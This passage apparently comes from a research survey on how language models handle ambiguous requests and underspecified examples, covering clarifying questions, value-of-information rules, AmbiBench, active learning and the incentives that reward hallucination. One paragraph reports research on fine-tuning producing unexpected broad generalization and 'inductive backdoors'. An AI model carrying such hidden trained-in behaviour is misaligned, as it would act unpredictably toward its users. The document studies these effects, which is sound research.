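General chat models of the time did little better. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) collected about 12,000 requests, some clear and others with double meanings, unclear pronouns or missing details such as a time or place. ChatGPT, the best model tested, told ambiguous requests from clear ones with an average accuracy of 54%, close to chance. Human judges found about half of its clarifying questions helpful. When a request lacked a detail, about half of the unhelpful questions asked about the wrong thing. For the other kinds of request, most of the unhelpful questions were too vague to answer usefully or asked for something the user had already said.

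Models have since improved at the first two steps. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, the newest being GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives an example of better question-writing. When told to "organize" a list, GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting it, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Coder began by asking about the structure of the items.

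But models seldom use this ability unprompted. When Su and Cardie asked the same models to answer the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of them. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only on about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages. The prompt told the models to answer, which may have discouraged them from asking. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) left models free to answer or ask, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still usually assumed an interpretation and answered in the first turn.

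### Four ways to respond

It is sometimes reasonable for a model to assume one reading of an ambiguous request. When a model detects two possible readings, it can answer the more likely one without comment, state its assumption and proceed, answer both, or ask the user which one they meant.

Answering the most likely interpretation of a request takes the least of the user's time when the guess is right, but when it is wrong, the user may not notice. Someone who asks for the density of Mercury, meaning the planet, and receives 13.5 grams per cubic centimetre has no reason to suspect that the figure is for the metal. The model can fix this by briefly stating its assumption, provided that the user reads it and can still undo the result.

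Giving several answers works well when there are few of them and each is short. The ASQA benchmark requires a single long answer that covers all the readings of a question. In *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions*, Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2023) searched a database of unambiguous questions generated from Wikipedia, which improved coverage on ASQA by 15% in relative terms. But some requests have too many readings to list. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates questions that are visibly incomplete, like "Who won?", from questions whose ambiguity only a knowledgeable reader would notice. The best a system can do with the first kind is ask for more detail, but with the second it can offer a choice between specific readings.

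People seem to prefer a clarifying question to a list of answers. Lee and colleagues showed three annotators 100 ambiguous questions and had them choose between a list of all the answers and a clarifying question followed by one answer. The majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33, with no majority in the other eight. All three annotators preferred the list in only five cases, none of which had more than three interpretations. However, the annotators were comparing formats for somebody else's question, and a person in a hurry might choose differently.

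### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theory offers a rule for choosing among these responses, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. A system should ask when it expects the reply to improve the outcome by more than the interruption costs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule to language models. They write b(θ) for the probability that the user has intent θ, and U(θ, a) for the value of action a to a user with that intent. Without asking, the best expected value the system can achieve is

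V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

A question q can receive several replies. Reply y has probability p(y) and changes the system's probabilities from b to b_y, after which the system again takes the best action. The value of the question is the expected improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The system picks the question with the highest value and asks it only if that value exceeds the cost of asking, c.

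Suppose a user asks for a summary of last quarter's sales. There is an 80% chance that they mean the calendar quarter and a 20% chance that they mean the company's financial quarter, which has different dates. A summary of the wrong quarter wastes ten minutes of the user's time, and answering a question takes one minute. If the system summarises the calendar quarter without asking, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes. The system should ask, because the user can prevent that loss by spending one minute on a reply.

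In general, if a request has two readings and choosing the wrong one loses L minutes, the system should ask when the chance of a wrong guess is greater than c/L, where c is the time a question takes. Here that threshold is 10%. If the wrong summary wasted only four minutes, the expected loss from guessing would be 0.8 minutes, less than the one minute a question takes, so the system should just answer. It should also just answer if the loss is ten minutes but the user has only a 40% chance of knowing which quarter they need, because asking would then save an average of only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 minutes.

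The other two responses can be better than either. Suppose a stated assumption takes 0.1 minutes to read, a user who sees the wrong one can correct it in three minutes, and a second summary takes 1.5 minutes to read.

| Response | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Summarise the calendar quarter without comment | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |
| Summarise both quarters | 1.5 |
| Ask first | 1.0 |
| State the assumption and proceed | 0.1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.7 |

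With these figures, the system should state its assumption. If the answer were a single number instead of a summary, giving both answers would probably be easiest. If the system were about to email every customer, asking first would be better, because an assumption stated afterward would come too late.

The safest action may not be the one the user most likely meant. Suppose "clear out these files" means "delete them" with 80% probability and "archive them" with 20%. If wrongly deleting the files wastes 100 minutes and wrongly archiving them wastes one, the expected loss is 20 minutes for deleting and 0.8 minutes for archiving. The same reasoning applies to MIRI's cooking robot, which assumes that cats are not food.

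A fixed confidence threshold ignores these differences in stakes. To show this, Dong and colleagues mixed an animal guessing game with a disease diagnosis task, in which right answers were worth 1 point and 10 points respectively. In their method, the language model proposed questions with a fixed set of replies, estimated the probability of each reply and re-estimated the user's intent after each one, while a program calculated whether asking was worthwhile. With 0.01 points deducted per question, this method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across these and two other tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

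Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free, but someone still has to specify, on the same scale, how valuable a right answer is and how much a question burdens the user. Researchers choose both values in an experiment. An assistant has to estimate how much an unfamiliar user minds being interrupted, and in a long task that also depends on when it asks. The method also evaluates only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that helps only after a follow-up.

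The rule defines precisely when a question is necessary, as MIRI's requirement that a system query its user only when necessary demands. But that requirement is hard to meet while also avoiding all significant mistakes. If misreading a request is 10,000 times as bad as asking a question, the system should ask whenever the chance of misreading exceeds one in 10,000. The methods for finding and weighing readings are far too inaccurate to estimate such small chances, so a system this cautious would ask about nearly everything.

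### Training by what happens next

Models may avoid asking clarifying questions partly because of how developers collect human preferences. A person comparing two responses normally doesn't see how the conversation would continue, so a complete answer to the wrong question can look better than a clarifying question. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) instead scored each response by how the conversation turned out.

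Researchers created one simulated user for each accepted answer to a question. If the question is "What is the density of mercury?", one user wants the metal's density and the other wants the planet's. A direct answer satisfies only one of them, so it scores 50%. If the model instead asks "The metal or the planet?", each user replies and the model answers each one. Asking then scores 100% if both answers are right. If answering directly and asking tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair.

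In three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this training raised the F1 of the final answers to between 33% and 37%, about four to six points higher than training with a conventional reward model. These models always asked a question. The training taught much less about when to ask than about what to ask. When a Llama 2 model could choose between asking and answering, its choices agreed with the human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did somewhat better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly.

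The scoring may be part of the cause. Because every accepted answer gets one simulated user, a reading that one person in a hundred intends counts as much as the reading everyone else intends. In the sales example, the calendar quarter would have a weight of 50% instead of 80%, so the model would learn to ask too often.

### Rewarding information

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question for how much the user's reply helps the model predict what the user wants. During training, the researchers know the user's true goal G, a text of n tokens. They compare the probability that the model gives this text before and after the exchange:

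R = (1/n) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

Here x is the conversation so far, Q is the question, and A is the reply. If the typical probability per token rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. The reward is zero if the model doesn't ask or if the reply adds nothing, and negative if the reply is misleading.

They used reinforcement learning with this reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents in a simulation. Across five agents, the model improved the success rate by an average of 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. In a closer comparison on 165 shop and airline tasks, success rose from 15.4% without questions to 17.8% with the trained model. Training the same model on another language model's ratings of question quality instead lowered success to 13.2%. These differences are small, but they are consistent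 with the suspicion that a question can sound sensible without being useful.

### Relevant questions that the user can answer

A relevant question is useless if the user cannot answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with software bug reports, where running a program's tests shows whether a fix worked. They had GPT-5 remove information from real reports, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7% on 700 reports. They estimated that details of the error, such as its message, mattered most, although the margins of error overlapped too much for a firm ranking.

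They also compared questions that the full report could answer with questions it could not. Users can usually answer requests for something they can see or do, such as "Share the stack trace", the list of function calls that led to the error. They seldom know enough about the program's internals to answer a question like "What is the middleware execution order?" As the number of questions grew, success did not steadily improve, and the share of answerable questions fell.

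The researchers used these findings to train an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the average of four scores:

1. the share of questions that the report does not already answer;
2. the share that are not near-copies of other questions, including those asked about other reports;
3. the share that the full report can answer;
4. the average importance of the information the questions ask for.

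The scores apply in this order, and a set of questions that fails one check gets no reward. Otherwise the model could do well on the third score by asking for information the user has already given. The table shows the results on 250 reports. The same coding agent did the repairs each time.

| Who asks | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
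| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved about as many tasks as GPT-5 (only three more) but asked 41% fewer questions. It asked about error details in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. For one report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the full report could not answer, and CLARITI asked none.

The importance weights came from the same collection of reports as the test, which may have helped CLARITI a little. It is also not entirely clear why the training works. Leaving out the answerability score cut success to 24.4%, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions are actively harmful. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain the drop in success. Even after full training, most of the model's questions either could not be answered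 from the full report or were already answered in the shortened one.

### The burden of asking

Simply telling a model to ask more questions tends to replace one kind of error with another. Dutta and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with no special instruction, with an instruction to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, and with a longer prompt refined by examining mistakes in 600 conversations. They counted wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions, and called a conversation clean if it had none of these. The first three columns of figures are averages per conversation on AmbigQA. Irrelevant questions count for less when they come early.

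| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean, AmbigQA | Clean, database requests | Clean, chart requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32% | 36% | 20% |
| Ask if ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| Refined prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39% | 45% | 32% |

The instruction to ask questions prevented about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions on AmbigQA, but it more than doubled the length of the conversations, and the final answers were slightly less accurate. It was worthwhile for charts, where requests left more choices open. The refined prompt did best on all three datasets, but its gains may be smaller elsewhere because the 600 conversations came from those same datasets.

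The low scores for GPT-5.4 without instructions exaggerate the problem. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 ambiguous AmbigQA questions into 3,649 test cases, one for each reading, and counted every case equally. A model that always answered one valid reading of each question would have a clean conversation in only 31% of cases, almost exactly GPT-5.4's score. If most real users intend the most likely reading, answering it immediately would satisfy far more than 31% of them.

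*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes the burden on the user in its score. A conversation earns 1 if the system identifies what the user wants, with deductions for every token the system writes and for useless questions. Regret is how far this score falls below that of a reference strategy that knows the possible intents and the questions that separate them. It rises if the system answers too early or keeps asking after the user's meaning is clear. Models with similar final accuracy could differ substantially in how efficiently they reached it. This benchmark also treats all intents as equally likely, but it leaves out questions where one meaning clearly dominates, so the assumption does less harm.

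All these experiments on training and conversation use simulated users, which are often too helpful. Deng and colleagues found that a simulated user that reveals the goal even when asked a vague question teaches the model to ask vague questions, so they switched to one that gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. In Zhang, Knox and Choi's experiment, the simulated user had access to the answer to the original question. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but hints may have remained. This could explain why asking raised Llama 2's F1 from 25% to 38% even on questions with only one accepted answer, where there should have been little to clarify. A real person who asks a factual question can't give such hints, because they don't know the answer.

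Real users can also be unsure what they want, contradict themselves or change the subject. Ta and colleagues simulate such replies. Dutta and colleagues, who say they did not intend to imitate real people, simulate a user who states fixed preferences and tells the model to use its best judgment about everything else. A simulated user never gets tired of questions, so the researchers choose how heavily to penalize asking. Measuring the burden on real users would take trials in which people bring their own requests and can stop replying when they lose patience.

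## Examples that fit more than one rule

People who find a task hard to describe can instead give a model a few labelled examples and have it label the next case. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns the task from its prompt while its parameters stay the same. It is the closest analogue in language models to the problem MIRI described in 2016, since a few sentences can fit several rules, as the tank photographs did. Broad pretraining helps the model guess the intended rule, but MIRI wanted the system to report that the examples fit more than one. Few experiments measure this separate ability.

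### A sentence that separates the rules

Suppose a user wants to sort sentences and provides four examples.

- "The duck is in the museum": yes
- "The horse is in the hotel lobby": yes
- "The student is in the meadow": no
- "The reporter is in the canyon": no

Both "yes" sentences mention an animal and take place indoors. The user's rule might require an animal, an indoor setting, both, or at least one of the two. The table shows how each rule would label four new sentences.

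| New sentence | Animal | Indoors | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bear is in the theatre | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The hiker is in the prairie | no | no | no | no |
| The snake is in the river | yes | no | no | yes |
| The critic is in the restaurant | no | yes | no | yes |

Labels for the bear and the hiker would not help the system choose between the rules, and neither would a thousand more examples of the same two kinds. To choose between "animal" and "indoors", it should ask, "Is 'The snake is in the river' a yes or a no?" To separate all four rules, it also needs a label for the critic. It could instead ask about the rule directly: "Do you want sentences about animals, sentences set indoors, or only sentences with both?"

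Whether the system should ask which rule the user means depends on the sentences the user still has to sort. If 50 of the next 1,000 would get different labels under the two single-feature rules, and each rule is equally likely, guessing will cause 25 wrong labels on average, and one reply from the user would prevent them all. If the rules agree on all 1,000, the system has no reason to ask.

Asking about "The student is in the cave" would repeat the tank network's mistake of asking about grey pictures. A user sorting by animals will answer "no" because a student is not an animal, but a system unsure whether caves count as indoors may take the answer to mean that they don't.

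### AmbiBench

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a benchmark built from sentences of this kind. Most of the words above come from its lists. AmbiBench has six rules in three pairs. One pair is the type of subject (human or animal) and the location. Another is whether the sentence mentions a religious leader and whether its pronoun is "he" or "she". The third is whether the sentence contains a proper noun and whether it contains a negation.

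In the first experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences that fitted both of two possible rules, then had to label a third on which the rules disagreed. The instruction either stated the rule or indicated only that the category was withheld. When it stated the rule, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did almost as well. The other models did poorly, including smaller ones with feedback training and models of 175 billion parameters or more without it.

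When the instruction didn't state the rule, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing, except that people scored 100% on negation. They apparently found "is not" so noticeable that they assumed it was the rule, which would have been wrong whenever the intended rule was the proper noun. The only valid answers were the two labels, so a model that recognised the ambiguity would have scored no better than one that guessed.

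The second experiment withheld the rule but gave up to 20 random examples, with the correct label after each. The first example can't separate the two rules, because the participant doesn't yet know which letter stands for what. Each later one has a 50% chance of doing so, so both rules still fit n examples with probability

(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that the examples still fit more than one rule is about 6% after five examples and 0.2% after ten. An ideal learner would make no mistakes once the examples had separated the rules. All the models did much worse than this ideal, but text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the 96 human participants. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling this superhuman, since people may tire over 20 sentences. Size alone did not help, since the 6.7-billion-parameter curie model beat the 175-billion-parameter davinci. Feedback training made curie worse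 and davinci much better.

They suspected that the feedback data included ambiguous instructions followed by examples that clarified them. To test this, they fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and evaluated it on the other two. The fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to outperform it over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied made no difference. *Watch and Learn* (2026) reports a related result for models that learn from example images. Training improved scores by 17 to 22 points when the model had to work out the rule itself, but by only about 12 when the prompts stated it. Models seem to learn to use examples carefully only when they need them to work out the task.

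The researchers also tested a more realistic case, in which a company employee asks a model to write commands that create online storage for different people. The request includes two examples, which both happen to have Japanese names and a data centre in Japan. When the next person had a name of a different origin, text-davinci-002 sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes switched. It switched far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one more example with a name of the same origin almost eliminated the problem, but an employee could easily miss the wrong location in a long command and so never think to add that example.

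### Which rule a model prefers

AmbiBench's rules are about equally natural, but real examples often fit one obvious rule and one odd one. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sets of 16 examples that fitted two rules. In one set, the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could depend on sentiment or on topic. The models then labelled 1,200 texts on which the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. The share of labels that match a rule shows how strongly the model prefers it, and 50% means no preference.

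The base model davinci and the instruction-trained text-davinci-002 were both much more likely to classify text by sentiment than by topic, length, punctuation or the presence of a particular word. On tasks that involve a pair of texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, davinci tended to use superficial features like shared words, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the rule the dataset's creators intended. On toxic comments, neither model clearly favored one rule.

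These preferences are useful when they match the user's intention, as they usually will for sentiment. Si and colleagues tested how easily a user could override them by changing the prompt to favour the less obvious rule. The table shows how often the models then followed that rule, averaged over all datasets.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
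| Labels that hint at the rule, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction that states the rule | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples replaced with ones that separate the rules | 65.5% | 51.6% |

On average, text-davinci-002 favoured the intended rule only slightly when the prompt stated it. Eight examples that contradicted the rule it usually preferred had even less effect, although a learner that discards contradicted rules would have scored 100%. The effects varied widely between rules. For pairs of sentences from government documents or fiction, labels that named the source raised the score from 29% to 95%. When the intended rule was whether the two sentences shared the same words, stating it lowered the score slightly.

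Newer models make better use of descriptions, at least when they reason first. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures a description by the number of examples it could replace. In a test problem with five unknown quantities, a very specific description is worth about 106 examples if it is certain to describe the right task. With a 10% chance that it describes another task, it is worth only 4.7 examples at first. Its value rises to 83.5 after the model has seen 100 examples, because they show whether to trust the description. Every language model tested without reasoning made far too little use of highly specific descriptions, but most came close to the ideal with reasoning. GPT-3 answered Si and colleagues' questions without reasoning, which may partly explain why instructions had so little effect, though the tasks are too different for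 a direct comparison.

Fine-tuning examples can also fit an unexpectedly broad rule. In *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, researchers fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Both "use old bird names" and "speak as if from the 19th century" fit the training examples. The researchers warn in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that such behaviour is hard to predict from the training set alone. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) proposes adding a description of the intended rule to the training signal, but this helps only if the developer has thought of the rule to exclude.

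### Choosing which cases to have labelled

More examples help only if they distinguish between the possible rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared two pools of ten examples, one compatible with several rules and one that pointed more clearly to a single rule. Models given two, four or eight examples did better with the second pool, and the difference generally grew with the number of examples. But a user who doesn't know that a second rule fits can't choose examples to exclude it, so it would help if the system chose them.

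Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with image and text classifiers in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (2022), which cites MIRI's agenda as a source of the problem. In active learning, the system chooses which cases a person should label. Their procedure repeats four steps.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on a small set of labelled examples.
2. Have it predict labels for a larger pool of unlabelled ones.
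3. Ask a person to label the cases where the probability of the model's favourite label is lowest.
4. Add these to the training set and start again from the original pretrained model.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of edited photographs of land birds and waterbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear against a matching background, so a model can do well by detecting water instead of examining the bird. Half the test pictures have mismatched backgrounds. The table compares active learning with choosing cases at random. The last column shows how many times more labels random choice needed than active learning did to reach random choice's final accuracy.

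| Task | Gain in accuracy (points) | Labels needed by random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird or waterbird | 11 | 5 times as many |
| Animal species, from wildlife cameras in new places | 9 | 1.8 times |
| Whether a photo shows a person, when people usually appear near buildings | 2 | 1.6 times |
| Star rating of a review by a new reviewer | 1 | 1.3 times |

The model queried birds on mismatched backgrounds far more often than chance, although it had not been given any indication that backgrounds mattered. Models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own cases, and sometimes did worse. A likely reason is that a pretrained model already represents both the bird and the background, so a waterbird in a forest gives it conflicting evidence and lowers its confidence. The researchers' check supports this explanation only weakly. A simple classifier identified the combination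 of bird and background from a pretrained model's activations 40% of the time, compared with 31% without pretraining and 25% by chance.

*Plex* (2022) found a similar but smaller benefit on image tasks, where large pretrained models needed about 20% to 30% fewer labels when they chose which cases to label. The method did no better than random choice on tumour slides and satellite images, which look very different from the pretraining pictures. It also can't select a kind of case that is missing from the pool, so it would have failed in the tank story if nobody had photographed a Soviet tank under cloud. It always requests as many labels as it is allowed, because it ranks cases by confidence and doesn't check whether the rule is still in doubt.

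### Questioning people about their preferences

A language model can invent its own test cases instead of drawing them from a pool, and it can also ask about the rule directly. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) studied this with GPT-4 and 388 participants. The topics were which articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 questioned some participants for five minutes in one of three ways: asking them to judge invented cases, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open questions. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for articles only, labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then used what each person had provided to predict their answers to new cases.

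Questioning gave better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also included speed. Yes-or-no questions did better in every setting, though the difference was not statistically significant for the moral questions. People generally found the questioning no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

For email addresses, predictions based on the paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". People may state a rule they don't follow, which is a problem for any system that asks users which rule they mean. Asking about a specific case avoids this problem. However, like the active learning method, GPT-4 kept asking questions until time ran out, whether or not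 anything important was still undecided.

Developers also train models and robots on people's choices between two options. They use these choices to infer a reward function, a formula that scores each option. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that such choices do not, in general, determine a unique reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding ten points to every score changes none of the choices. The ambiguity matters more when two features always occur together. If people always preferred the longer answer, and it was also always the more accurate one, the data would not show which feature they valued.

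Recent work on robots addresses this kind of gap. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a person's demonstrations to clarify an ambiguous spoken or written command. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that can tell which features of a task its teacher conveyed poorly. The robot asks the person to choose between options that differ in those features and explains what to look for, whereas earlier systems asked for another demonstration. In simulation, it did up to 30.8% better than standard active preference learning when it could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and each made the other more effective. Of the systems described here, this robot comes closest to MIRI's goal, because it identifies what the teaching left undecided and asks about it.

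### Reporting that several rules fit

To report an ambiguity in words, a language model has to be able to state the competing rules, which is harder than following them. After seeing 20 AmbiBench examples, the best models could often name the withheld category when it was a religious leader or a proper noun, but they struggled to state the other four rules even though they applied them well.

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) found the same weakness in four newer models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 100 or 200 examples, enough to leave only one possible rule. The models often predicted new labels accurately but stated the rule wrongly, usually by adding irrelevant conditions. Reasoning before the answer did not reliably help. Training the models both to state rules and to predict labels did help, and the improvement carried over to rules with a different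 structure. A system that can't put its rules into words could still ask about the snake in the river, because it only needs to find a sentence on which its predictions conflict.

Some evidence suggests that models represent competing rules internally. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gave models three examples of one arithmetic rule and one of another. Probes on the activations detected both rules at once. Because these examples contradicted each other, it is unclear whether the same probes would work when every example fits both rules.

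*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether models can find all the explanations that fit. In one task, the model is told what happens when someone disturbs one part of a system, and has to propose diagrams of which parts affect which. In another, it is shown a structure of blocks from above and has to propose possible arrangements. A program has a list of every valid answer, and the model makes as many proposals as there are valid answers. On the original versions of these tasks, the best models found at least 95% of the answers. The table shows the results for larger sets.

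| Model | Share found of 160 diagrams | Share found of 125 block structures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 65% |
| Grok-4 | 58% | 79% |
| (Random valid answers, with repeats) | 63% | 63% |

Every proposal from the three models was valid, but many were repeats. The models did not do much better than a program that picks valid answers at random without remembering them, whose expected result is in the last row. They also favoured simple explanations. In a test with logical formulas, none of seven models initially found a valid formula with more than three operators. Four of them found some when asked for formulas of each length in turn, with Grok-4 reaching 17%.

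A system can flag an ambiguity without listing every rule that fits the examples. It needs only one plausible alternative to the rule it would otherwise use. A preference for simple rules may help by preventing needless questions about contrived ones. But when the user's real rule is complicated, this preference may lead the system to offer a choice between two wrong rules.

The models in *HypoSpace* looked for alternatives because the task required it, but a user who provides four labelled sentences and a fifth to sort doesn't ask for them. The tests by Tamkin and colleagues and by Si and colleagues allowed only a label as an answer, so they can't show whether a model would have pointed out the ambiguity if allowed to.

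## Why training and scoring reward guessing

Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give a model no credit for saying that it doesn't have an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that plausible falsehoods originate in pretraining, and that such tests help explain why models still present them as facts. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

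Their introductory example is the question "What does PGGB stand for?", which they asked three chatbots in November 2025. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

### From judging text to writing it

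Writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, because a writer has to reject every false statement that comes to mind. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for pretrained models. They assume that the training text contains no errors, which rules out bad sources as the explanation for a model's false statements.

The argument starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The researchers then imagine a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid, and the other half are errors picked evenly at random. To use the language model as a judge, they count a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 links the model's mistakes as a judge to its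 mistakes as a writer:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes texts that are above the 1/|E| cut-off and how often those same texts occur in the source of the training text.

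Suppose the only texts are the 365 possible statements of one person's birthday, and a model with no information about the date gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as false. Its only mistake is the true statement, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 50%. No text is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate is then at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

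The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid texts each make up only half the test. The model writes any false text it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, but that text appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|E|). If the model rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the source, it gets 15% of the test wrong. If δ is zero, 30% of what it writes also falls below the cut-off. Nearly all of that 30% must be false, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

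Pretraining tends to make δ small because correcting the mismatch that δ measures would improve the model's predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues gave much the same reason for the calibration of base models.

### Facts that appear once

A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a birthday it has never read, because birthdays don't follow patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, compares this to sorting pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to separate cats from dogs, but no algorithm could sort the pets by birthday.

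Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays the model has to supply will be ones it has never read. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but they indicate how many others are missing.

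A calibrated pretrained model therefore errs on at least about 20% of birthdays. The exact bound in Kalai and colleagues' Theorem 3, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of the N training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once. |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples and δ at zero, the corrections lower the bound from 20% to 18%. With a million examples, they lower it to about 8%, so the simple version of the rule needs a very large training set. The researchers also prove that some calibrated model achieves an error rate close to sr.

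The result explains why models rarely get capital cities wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training text. It doesn't explain why models have been notorious for inventing book and article references, most of which should appear more than once because authors publicise their work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may be a poor way of storing such facts. Theorem 1 also covers errors of this kind. For example, an old-fashioned model that predicts each word from the previous two makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". It therefore chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

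### What the theorems assume

Theorem 3 assumes that each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way and is chosen at random, independently of the other answers. It also assumes that the training text consists of questions and answers from the same source as the questions users ask. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when it fails, when the training text contains falsehoods, or when a fact can be worded in several ways.

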